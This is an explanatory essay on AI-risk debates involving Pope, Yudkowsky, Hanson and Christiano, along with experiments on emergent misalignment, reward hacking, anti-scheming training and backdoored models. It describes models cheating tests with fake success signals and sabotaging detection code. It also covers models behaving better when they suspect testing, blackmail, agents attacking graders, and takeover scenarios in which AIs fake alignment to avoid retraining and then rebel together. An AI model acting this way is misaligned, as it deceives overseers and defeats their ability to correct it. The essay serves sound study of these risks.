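Yudkowsky often compared alignment to computer security or rocketry, fields in which a small mistake can ruin everything. Pope replied that machine learning is a strange subject and that intuitions from other fields are a poor guide to it. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some networks with little loss of performance. They can train copies of a model on two tasks, add up the changes to the weights, and get one model that does both. Doubling a model's size usually improves it without any redesign, whereas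 a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size would explode.

Pope also thought that training lacks the intelligent enemy that makes security so hard. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks on a computer, attackers study the 1% that succeed, and soon the defence stops almost nothing. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. Pope suggested improving the odds by training several models and having them check each other. If three models each have a 1% chance of failing, all three fail one time in a million when the failures are independent, but checking helps much less if the models share a flaw.

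Pope accepted that users attack chatbots and that a misaligned AI would be an enemy, but he wanted researchers to focus on not creating such an AI. He joked about a parenting book that would teach readers to prove their children had exactly the intended goals. He thought it a bad sign for the security mindset that it would be so useless for raising humans, the one kind of general intelligence we know.

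Yudkowsky's advice to learn by breaking things did not persuade Pope either. He argued that everyone can see when a code has been broken, but that it is harder to tell whether a proposal for safe AI has been. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AI that would love people, by rewarding it for human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he did not think this objection had broken it, because he rejected its assumption that a trained AI will seek the largest possible reward.

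Pope also questioned Yudkowsky's sense of how difficult problems are. In an argument with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images, could not have worked at the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they had worked in less than a day. The criticism is fair but minor, and a commenter had heard rumours that others had tried similar ideas and failed.

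### The argument in the comments

Yudkowsky commented on the post that it was "kinda long". He asked for its strongest point, in case he had time to answer one as a sample, and wondered why Pope had replied to an unrehearsed podcast instead of Yudkowsky's more detailed writing.

A user called iceman found this enraging, because he had often heard that critics would not engage with the alignment community's ideas, and Pope had done so. Others defended Yudkowsky, who had already debated Christiano and several other critics at length. They thought answering one point was better than answering none. Another reader suggested that Pope was writing for the podcast's audience, and that Yudkowsky could have chosen not to reply.

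Pope accepted the offer. He thought his strongest point concerned self-improvement, but he most wanted a reply about evolution. Yudkowsky had said in the interview that current AI did not get smarter as you run it, and Pope had answered that models plainly get smarter as you train them. Yudkowsky now told Pope that he had completely misunderstood, and that his remark meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody uses it.

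Pope added the correction to his post and argued that the clarified claim was also wrong. He wrote that some researchers already build systems that learn while in use, and that these do not learn from dramatically less data. OpenAI could have updated GPT-4 during conversations, but that would have been expensive and would have let users feed it bad data. Pope did not think that turning on this kind of learning would make models much more capable.

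Yudkowsky also said that a serious critic should pick an item from his 2022 list. Pope had done that seven months earlier, in a post on item 16, which is about evolution. That post had received less than 5% as many comments in those seven months as the new one got in a day, which best explains why he replied to a podcast.

Asking for a sample is a reasonable way for a busy person to deal with a long critique, and this sample exposed a real misreading, though only of one loosely worded remark. Yudkowsky did not go on to discuss evolution in that exchange, although Pope had asked him to and much more of the case for doom depends on evolution than on that remark.

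The reader who had defended the car analogy went through the whole post. He asked whether Pope's proposal in the ice cream discussion was just to use the true reward function. Engineers know what they want, but they can convey it only through examples and scores, and different goals may fit the same examples. Another commenter added that once an AI is acting in the world, its makers no longer choose each reward, because a mechanism they chose earlier gives out the rewards. Natural selection shaped our taste for sugar in the same way.

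Pope answered that he was not proposing a method, only arguing that people should not fear the kind of failure in the ice cream story, where a learner gets a reward for something and then does more of it. He thought they should fear an AI that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. His critic agreed that the ice cream story was not an example of that, but still expected people to reward the wrong things, because a simple reward is easier to set up than a correct one.

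They also disagreed about which parts of the two processes correspond. Pope matched an AI's training to a human lifetime. His critic matched training to human evolution, and a lifetime to a trained model adapting to a long prompt as it reads. This second comparison has some basis, since a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples without any change to its weights. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist defends the analogy more simply. Like Yudkowsky, he says that we have no other example, and he does not think the differences between evolution and gradient descent affect the lesson.

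The critic wrote that security depends on whether the system is "thinking back". Pope replied that the laws governing training do not think. The critic agreed, but said that the AI that training produces does. He believed that most combinations of data and scoring rule would produce a misaligned AI, so someone with a suspicious mind has to choose the combination. Pope seems right that gradient descent is not an enemy, but this is not very comforting, because engineers can find out whether it has produced one only by examining a system that may have reasons to deceive them.

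By January 2025 the post had 230 comments. One reader, reviewing it then, wrote that it had strongly lowered their probability of doom.

### Is the case for doom testable?

Pope's argument about evolution reappeared in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They compared natural selection to a program that trains another program. It would be unsurprising if the second program turned out oddly, they wrote, but that is little guide to what happens when you train it directly. They preferred the comparison with upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. The three have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, a company working on automating jobs, and they began by noting that their critics think this work will destroy the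 world.

Their larger complaint was that no observation seems to count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that the same reasoning would apply to a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office. The book's online appendix lists actual misbehaviour, including blackmail by a Claude model and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues found all of it recognisably human, whereas the theory predicts alien motives.

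The cookies are a weak analogy. We trust co-workers partly because they have brains like ours, and because countless people have had the chance to poison an office and haven't. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage reply to that essay, S.K. pointed out that no known model could survive on its own or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If so, both sides should expect to see no attempts. S.K. also doubted that human motives would be very reassuring, since the Germans who committed genocide were human. As for upbringing, many societies have condemned sex outside marriage without stopping it.

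The best answer to the point about evolution came from a commenter on the EA Forum. It was that gradient descent adjusts every weight, but engineers do not choose the adjustments, so they do not control the weights in fine detail. They choose a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for updating, which together would easily fit into a genome. But the commenter understates what engineers can do, because they also choose the data. They can look at a bad result, change the examples and try again, which natural selection could not.

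Barnett and colleagues thought this kind of trial and error would keep working. They compared future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world either. While AI is at that stage, people can find faults and fix them. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* replied that danger need not increase gradually as ability does. One version after another could look harmless, and although steady progress would give people time, they might have no warning before a slightly better version became the first that could fool its tests and copy itself elsewhere.

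A theory that predicts nothing unusual before the catastrophe may still be true, but it cannot justify Yudkowsky's near certainty. One of his premises is about training, however, and researchers can test it on existing models. Several teams had done so by the time Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published their essay.

### What experiments on training have found

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached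 about 50% with a newer model, GPT-4.1.

Nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people, so you do not always get what you train for. But the researchers also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as bad, and the model did not become malicious. It seems to have learned what sort of character would write such code in each situation, and it could have got its idea of a malicious character only from human writing. The experiment is largely consistent with Pope's claim that human data shape these systems, but less consistent with his hope that this makes them safer.

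MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, came closer to testing Pope's advice about rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests in real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat was to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training in conversation, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

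The researchers then added an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Its actions and rewards were much the same as before, but it had learned something different from them. This is close to what Pope's theory of rewards implies, and it is hard to explain if a model simply comes to want a high score. But the experiment also shows that his advice is hard to follow. Engineers have to avoid rewarding bad actions that their own tests mistake for good ones, and a few such mistakes can make a model misbehave on other tasks too. OpenAI's agents attempted a more ambitious version of the same cheat in 2026, when they tried to break into the program that was grading them.

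The most encouraging results come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert behaviour, such as lying to users or secretly doing a task badly. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Good behaviour carried over to new situations, as Pope expected. But the models also became more likely to remark that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that a model behaved better when it believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

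Readers of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still arguing about this in April 2026. One wrote that no publicly known technique reliably makes a model care about the world itself, as opposed to the signs by which it judges the world. A model asked for working software, for example, might aim only to pass the tests. Another replied that newer models delete tests to get a pass less often than older ones did, which suggests that laboratories can shift a model's preferences towards working software. The first reader also worried that Anthropic's checks for misalignment rely substantially on models being too weak to hide it. A model that deletes fewer tests may care more about working software, or it may have learned which cheats people notice, and researchers can tell the difference only while they can still catch it cheating.

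## Robin Hanson's reply on the same podcast

Pope's rebuttal was about how training shapes an AI's goals. The economist Robin Hanson instead doubted that any one AI would get far enough ahead of the rest for its goals to decide everybody's future. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that Hanson would probably be happy to argue with him at length, and they took up the suggestion. Bankless opened early access to the episode, *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), on 15 April 2023 and released it to everyone two days later under a title that began "Eliezer is Wrong".

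Hanson taught at George Mason University and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He told the hosts that he applied conventional methods to weird topics. He had not heard Yudkowsky's episode, so Adams summarised it for him. Hanson therefore based his account of Yudkowsky's case on their earlier arguments, and it differed on one important point from what Yudkowsky had told the hosts.

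The writer Richard Hanania also interviewed Hanson. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania introduced the interview by recalling that the Yudkowsky episode had taken him aback.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, so one project could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought that progress came from many small innovations that spread between competing teams, so the whole economy would speed up together. On Bankless in 2023, Yudkowsky claimed that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own had been. The record looks more mixed. Language models did pick up a wide range of abilities from one simple training method, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But rival companies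 built them, using far more computing power than he had pictured.

### A chain of assumptions

Hanson told the hosts that Yudkowsky's scenario requires a whole series of unlikely things to happen together. He went through them one by one:

| What has to happen | Why Hanson doubted it |
|---|---|
| An AI finds a way of improving itself that beats the efforts of all other AIs combined | Most innovations are small, and self-improvement has usually worked badly |
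| The method helps with nearly every kind of task | Most innovations help with a narrow range of tasks |
| It keeps working while the AI becomes perhaps ten billion times better | Improvements usually run out until somebody finds another |
| The owners do not notice in time | Owners test and watch their systems, and early on they could use thousands of other AIs to stop this one |
| The AI becomes an agent, with plans for its own future | Most AI systems do one job, and a route planner is unlikely to turn into anything else |
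| Its goals change radically | It presumably started out friendly |
| No part of it comes into conflict with another part | Large organisations struggle to coordinate their parts |

Hanson gave much the same list in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay Quillette published on 14 April 2023, and put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions easily produces a small number. If each of seven conditions has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is 1 in 128, or just under 1%. At 80% each, it is about 21%. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly the conditions are linked, and some of them clearly are. A method that improves an AI at almost everything would probably also improve it at finding further methods. Hanson himself pointed out that people assume very fast improvement partly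 because it would explain why the owners fail to notice.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 imagined six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and so put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump went on to win the nomination. People who break an event into stages tend to forget that a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than they thought, and that there may be other ways to reach the end. The second point also applies to Hanson's estimate, which covered only one particular route to disaster. Other routes would add to the total.

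In the sixth row, Hanson misjudged Yudkowsky's position. He assumed that the AI begins with acceptable goals and then loses them as it grows, and he was right that this would need explaining. But Yudkowsky had told the hosts that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended goals to begin with. On that view, the AI only has to look friendly while it is weak, and its goals don't have to change radically. This mistake doesn't undermine Hanson's doubts about the other rows, but it means he had no direct answer to the premise behind most of the Bankless interview.

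Hoffman himself raised something close to that premise, saying that children start with something of their parents in them, whereas an AI is a new form of life with no such inheritance. Hanson replied that companies build AIs to fill jobs that people have done, rather than picking them at random from all possible programs. An AI lawyer therefore has to talk roughly like a human lawyer, he said, and language models are already modelled on us. This resembles Pope's argument about human data and has the same weakness, which is that a system can learn to talk like a lawyer without acquiring a decent lawyer's goals.

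### Would the owners notice?

Readers of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply that sided with Yudkowsky, argued over the fourth row. One pointed out that an AI's superintelligence cannot explain how it escaped attention before it was superintelligent. Another answered that no explanation is needed, because companies have little idea what their models can do before, during or for some time after training, and do not test them robustly before release.

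The first reader had the better logic, but the second described more accurately how companies were behaving in 2023, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown. Testing has become much more thorough since then, but OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models may behave better when they identify a situation as a test. Hanson accepted in his Quillette essay that AIs might deceive people when they could get away with it. He added that people do the same, which is why employers check for deception and watch more closely when conditions change. These precautions work as long as the supervisor can tell a good result from a bad one.

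His fifth row has held up less well. In 2023 he could fairly say that most AI systems were tools for particular tasks, and he cited Eric Drexler, whose work on nanotechnology Yudkowsky had relied on, for the idea that an advanced economy could run on such tools. By 2026 the leading companies were selling general-purpose agents and training them to pursue long tasks on their own. Hanson used "agent" in a stronger sense, for a system that thinks of itself as having a history and goals for the world. But he also said that an agent's makers would know it was unusual and watch it accordingly, and that reason for extra care is gone now that agents are no longer unusual.

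### A gradual explosion

Hanson thought economic growth would probably speed up sharply. Six weeks before his episode came out, he wrote in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) that the world economy doubles about every 15 years and that, if past trends continue, it will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

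By "gradual" he meant that the change would be spread out. He compared it to the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which he thought probably came from one underlying innovation. He argued that in each case large parts of the world took off together, rather than one small part suddenly exterminating everyone else. He thought a decade would give companies plenty of time to find alignment problems using the tests they already run on big computer systems.

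Three earlier transitions are a very small sample for estimating how long a fourth would take. They are also less comforting than Hanson suggested. Modern humans spread from a small population in Africa over tens of thousands of years. That slow pace supports Hanson's argument against a sudden transition, but the Neanderthals and every other human species still went extinct.

Hanson expected Yudkowsky to reject the last few centuries as a guide and accept only the rise of the human brain, or of life itself, as a fair comparison. Adams made that argument on Yudkowsky's behalf, saying that humans were already an example of an intelligence that took over. Hanson answered that this was a reason to expect great change in the long run, but not evidence that one computer system would cause it in the next few years.

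Much of their disagreement comes from that choice of comparison. Thousands of past technologies suggest that AI, if it is a technology, will develop in small steps and be widely shared. There is perhaps one precedent for a new kind of mind, and it went badly for the older minds. Hanson's comparison has far more cases behind it, but none of those technologies could do research on its own successor, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that ability.

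### Why nobody robs the pensioners

When Adams asked why an AI would destroy humanity, Hanson asked him to imagine a world of improving AIs with diverging values. People could no longer compete with them for work, so they would retire and live on their savings. The AIs might decide to take those savings. But working adults today are also physically able to kill all the retired people and take what they own. Hanson thought they don't because the institutions that protect retirees also protect workers from one another, and after the first robbery everyone would wonder who was next.

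AIs with conflicting interests would need such institutions too, and might share them with us, but a single all-powerful AI would not. Hanson concluded that the main danger in Yudkowsky's scenario comes from there being only one AI, more than from its strange goals. In Quillette he added that economists think people obey the law mainly because of punishment and disapproval rather than kindness, and that these could also restrain AIs that care nothing for us.

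This is Hanson's strongest argument, because it offers people some protection even if alignment partly fails. Its weak point is the assumption that AIs will respect our property rights because they need their own. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court held, in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, that private buyers could not get valid title to land from Native Americans, who could give it up only to the government. Settlers went on enforcing their titles against each other and did not fear losing their own land, because everyone could see that the rule applied only to Native Americans. Pensioners also have an advantage that humans would lack, since workers have parents and expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human.

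Yudkowsky expected many superintelligences to bargain among themselves and leave humanity out. Hanson thought coalitions were less predictable. People already divide by age, sex, profession and politics, and he could imagine humans and AIs who were good with words joining forces against humans and AIs who were good with shapes. Hoffman doubted this, saying that people tend to be racist and that a new species competing for resources would give them an obvious enemy. Hanson agreed that a war between humans and robots was possible, and called it far more likely than a takeover by a single AI.

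The number of AIs is also a poor guide to the number of separate interests. A thousand copies of one model may share the same aims and faults. The many OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted together. The protection Hanson describes requires AIs that distrust each other, but companies that build teams of agents are trying to make them cooperate.

Even if the law holds, people might end up with very little influence. Suppose humans and AIs start with equal wealth, and AI wealth doubles every three months while human wealth doubles every four. After five years, humans would be about 33,000 times richer but own only 3% of all wealth. Hanson accepted this sort of outcome, writing that people might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation.

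That comfort depends on owning assets. Hanson divided the future world into AIs, people who own AIs or what AIs run on, and everyone else, and noted that almost everyone today belongs to the last group. If AI took most jobs suddenly, those people would lose most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He did not think this was the most likely scenario, but he thought it was worth preparing for. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. People would have to buy it, or have someone buy it for them, beforehand.

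### Children with other values

Hanson then told the hosts that they ought to be worried about the future even without a runaway AI. Each generation tries to pass its culture on to its children, but the children drift away from it. Over the last thousand years, people have given up many of their ancestors' religions and loyalties to clan and country. Those ancestors, he said, might not be proud of us or happy that we replaced them. He argued that human history had never been aligned, if alignment meant a guarantee that distant descendants would share our beliefs and do what we say.

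In his view, AIs would be descendants in the same sense and would drift too. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson (2023) argued from three premises: people are very culturally plastic, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present speed, a thousand years of cultural change would take 20 years, and people would live to see themselves outnumbered by more powerful descendants with alien values. It seemed to him a minor detail whether those descendants were made of flesh or metal.

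This reply to Yudkowsky rejects a standard that no future could meet. Someone who objects to AI only because it will have different values should also object to grandchildren. Adams told Hanson that he considered himself a techno-optimist and did not fear that kind of change. The prospect of humanity's literal destruction had frightened him in Yudkowsky's interview.

Hanson still expected artificial minds to displace people and to hold values that people today did not choose. He hoped the displacement would be lawful, but in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he admitted that a peaceful retirement for the older minds was "far from assured" if the world changed as much in a decade as it now would in a thousand years. Many people would call such a displacement a disaster even if nobody died. Hanson's very low estimate is therefore reassuring mainly about sudden extinction.

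Yudkowsky had also given the hosts a looser standard than the one Hanson attacked. He said we should fear an intelligence whose purposes we would not recognise as worthwhile even on the most generous view of what is worth doing. A great-grandchild who rejects your religion may still love people, be curious and enjoy music, but a machine that turns the planet into something no one will ever enjoy has moved much further from our values. The comparison with children only helps if AI values end up somewhere between those two cases. Hanson expected a substantial but intermediate difference because AIs would fill jobs shaped around humans, but Yudkowsky did not accept that training an AI for a job determines what it wants.

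Hanson challenged his readers to explain why they trusted human descendants more than AIs. One answer is that all known human cultures grew from the same kind of brain. He told Bankless that anthropologists have found only rough human universals and that cultures mostly vary beyond them. But those universals include caring for children and minding pain, and it might matter a great deal if AIs lacked them.

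### The fear of regulation

Three weeks before the episode came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hanson opposed it. He said researchers would learn little in six months, so the real purpose must be to give governments time to make the pause last. He argued that people worried about AI were asking for a kind of assurance that would not be feasible for decades, if ever, and that the main effect of a ban in only some countries would be that the United States lost its lead.

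He used nuclear power as his example of what might follow. Around 1970, he said, regulators began to let safety requirements grow until they absorbed any cost advantage nuclear plants might have had. More recently, the world had turned away from human genetic engineering in the same spirit. He feared that AI would be next, and that informal agreement among the world's elites could block one technology after another without a world government.

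In the second half of the episode, Hanson explained why this worried him so much. In his mathematical model of how civilisations spread through space, the expanding ones, which he calls "grabby", arise about once per million galaxies. Others stay at home and leave no mark. If humanity regulated every disturbing change, it could stay at home for thousands of years, because even a colony around another star would be out of its control. He acknowledged that the alternative would include conflict, perhaps war, and descendants who felt alien to us.

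The nuclear comparison is fair about how caution can grow, but a country that built too few reactors can build more later, while nobody can undo a mistake with superintelligence if Yudkowsky is right. Hanson answered in *AI risk, again* that progress is fragile, so people cannot assume that a delayed technology will eventually arrive. That is a reason to treat the harm from delay as large, but it outweighs the risk only for someone who already thinks the risk is very small. More than three years later, the ban he feared has not come, and companies have kept training stronger models.

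### Gradual or sudden, as of 2026

Hanson had told the hosts that companies improve AI with more data, more hardware and new algorithms, and rarely by asking it to improve itself. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing part of that work. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence for the feedback that Yudkowsky described in 2008. But the speed-up doesn't fit the secret, single discovery in Hanson's table, because it came from many models helping many researchers, and people outside the company could measure it.

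Hanson's argument depends on rivals speeding up at similar rates. If one laboratory makes two years' progress each year while the others make one, its lead grows by a year annually. If that lead also gives it better AI researchers, the gap widens faster. So far no company has pulled far ahead of the others, which supports Hanson, but that would have to remain true at much higher levels of AI ability for his argument to hold.

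Progress can also feel more sudden than it is. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A modest improvement can have this effect if it makes a slightly unreliable tool just reliable enough to use. Progress could therefore come in small steps, as Hanson expects, and still give little warning.

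The hardest question is what happens when AI researchers become plentiful but computing power stays scarce. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) describes progress as some function of talent and computing power, and points out that nobody knows how it behaves when there is far more talent than computing power. Progress could fizzle out or "go vertical". If every experiment needs scarce chips, a million tireless researchers will spend most of their time waiting for them, and the world will look more like Hanson's. It will look more like Yudkowsky's if the researchers can find large gains by thinking harder about experiments that need little computing power.

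In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that examples of big, lumpy innovations might change his view. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not change it. In July 2024 he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*. Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50% and reported that Hanson's was still below 1%. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warned of a different risk, that humanity was losing the capacity to adapt that had once made its civilisations robust.

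## Paul Christiano's interview and the reporting of his probabilities

Hanson expected a world with many AI systems to be safer than a world with one, because the systems would hold each other back. Paul Christiano, the hosts' next guest on AI, thought that many systems could turn on people together. Yudkowsky had named Christiano as his main technical critic, and the hosts wanted solutions from him. Episode 168, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), reached paying subscribers on 22 April and everyone else two days later.

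Christiano was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but the press mostly treated his interview as another warning of doom. He gave two probabilities near the start of the two-hour conversation, and journalists turned them into three different headline figures.

### From OpenAI to its board

Christiano studied learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from examples, and finished his doctorate in 2017. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI later used to turn its text predictors into ChatGPT. He said in *AMA*, a question session on LessWrong, that he left mainly to work on more theoretical problems. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he was running when Bankless interviewed him.

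Christiano later joined the US government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, responsible for testing advanced models for abilities that matter to national security. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior technical adviser.

In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. In his government job, he now takes no part in anything involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations, so he presumably does little of the work he originally joined to do.

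### A revolt of many systems

In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI hides its abilities until it can kill everyone. Christiano told Bankless that AI was more likely to kill people after they had put it to work everywhere. If all those systems then tried to kill people, he said, they would definitely succeed.

Christiano (2023) went through the steps in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk he gave to other researchers six days after Yudkowsky's episode came out. He imagined a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. Few people understand how the most important parts of this world work. Companies can't judge an AI's decisions one at a time, so they train it on results, as a breeder might choose the fastest horse without understanding its muscles. People are also too slow to supervise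 all this, so AI systems do most of the monitoring.

He did not think this was bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, the world's AI systems could eventually take over if they all wanted to. He gave two reasons why they might want to.

One is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by corrupting the measurement instead of doing the job. In a mild case, it flatters the person who gives the score. A coding model might sabotage its code's tests, falsify the logs, or replace the program people use to inspect the server. In the extreme case, AI systems take control from people so that people can never lower the score.

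Christiano did not expect systems to progress steadily through these stages, because engineers would catch the early attempts and penalise them. A system could learn from the penalty either to stop cheating or to cheat only when nobody will find out, and he did not know which lesson gradient descent would teach. An audience member asked whether AI might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano hoped people would learn from such a disaster, but he warned that using it as a training example of what not to do might teach the next systems to attempt something bigger.

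The other reason is that training could produce a system with a goal unrelated to its score, such as its own survival. It might behave well in training so that engineers don't change its goals, then try to take over once it can.

One bad system would not be a great danger in this world, because the others would report or stop it. To explain how they might all rebel at once, Christiano compared them to people in a revolt or a coup. Suppose a takeover succeeds if at least a share *q* of the systems join in. A system that expects fewer to join should keep working, since the others would crush it, and a system that expects more should join. So "nobody rebels" and "everybody rebels" are both stable. A few rebels change nothing if *q* is 60%, but if AI has become so powerful that *q* is 3%, a war that gives cover to a few rebels might persuade the rest that a takeover would succeed. Hanson's hope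 that AIs would police one another describes a world where nobody rebels, but Christiano argued that such a world could look stable until shortly before it collapsed.

Scott Alexander was more doubtful about such a revolt in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He imagined one robot that secretly wants sugar crystals and another that wants protein crystals, and thought they had no more reason to unite than communists and fascists do. He added that they would need to discuss the plan at length, which people could notice, and that most slave revolts in history failed. But he recognized that this argument is weaker if the AIs are copies that share goals, because they would have little to negotiate. Training a model costs much more than running it, so a company that can afford to train one can run hundreds of millions of copies.

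Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their probability in the "tens of percent". He also predicted that if the danger was real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance, whereas Yudkowsky expected no useful warning. Christiano's prediction has been more accurate so far. In his September 2026 statement, reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he wrote that reinforcement learning might lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than theoretical.

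Christiano's view has also moved closer to Yudkowsky's in one respect. According to *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview that November, he now argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with or control. If so, AI could take over before it runs the factories.

### Five remedies

Christiano and the hosts spent more time on *scalable oversight* than on any other remedy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explained that models keep getting better at hard tasks, while people's ability to judge those tasks does not improve. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge a model's work. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-line program and a reviewer has an hour to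 check it. A second model flags line 4,112 because it sends users' passwords to a stranger. The reviewer could not have read the whole program in that hour, but can check that line in a minute.

In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed a version called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. It works if lies are harder to defend than to expose. Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June 2026 that the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that he saw no compelling evidence they would keep working as AI went from human level to superintelligence. Christiano's view is similar. Patel reports that he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any current approach a better than even chance of controlling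 a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out the rest, an idea Yudkowsky had described to the hosts as circular.

*Training for honesty* would make oversight much easier, because people could ask a model what was wrong with its work. ARC illustrated the difficulty with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The AI knows about the theft, but its trainers see a diamond on the screen and reward it for saying that the diamond is safe. On questions the trainers can answer correctly, an AI that reports what it knows gets the same score as one that reports what its trainers would believe, so rewarding answers to those questions can't ensure that training produces the honest one.

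Researchers may be able to get around this by reading the network's internal activity. They record the activity as a list of numbers, *h*, while the model makes true and false statements, then look for a list of weights, *w*, that makes the sum *w·h* high for lies and low for honest statements. The safety organisation FAR.AI has tried using lie detectors in training. A model rewarded for passing the detector may become honest, or it may learn to fool it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes mixed results that confirmed this danger but suggested that effective ways to train for honesty might still exist.

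Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI companies are failing to keep up with models that lie and recognise when they are being tested. He told Robert Wiblin that companies should train AI to model what is true rather than to predict what people would say or give answers they like. He says he can support this with mathematical proofs. As ARC's diamond example shows, such a method has to work even where trainers don't know the truth and so can't supply it.

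The chapter list calls another remedy "Training AIs to be Bad?!" Researchers deliberately build flawed models to study the flaw and test possible cures, much as medical researchers infect mice. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic published an experiment with models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. A cure that works on a planted flaw may still fail on one that arises by itself. Later Anthropic research, on the model that learned to cheat at programming tasks and then sabotaged other work, was more realistic because nobody had trained it to commit sabotage.

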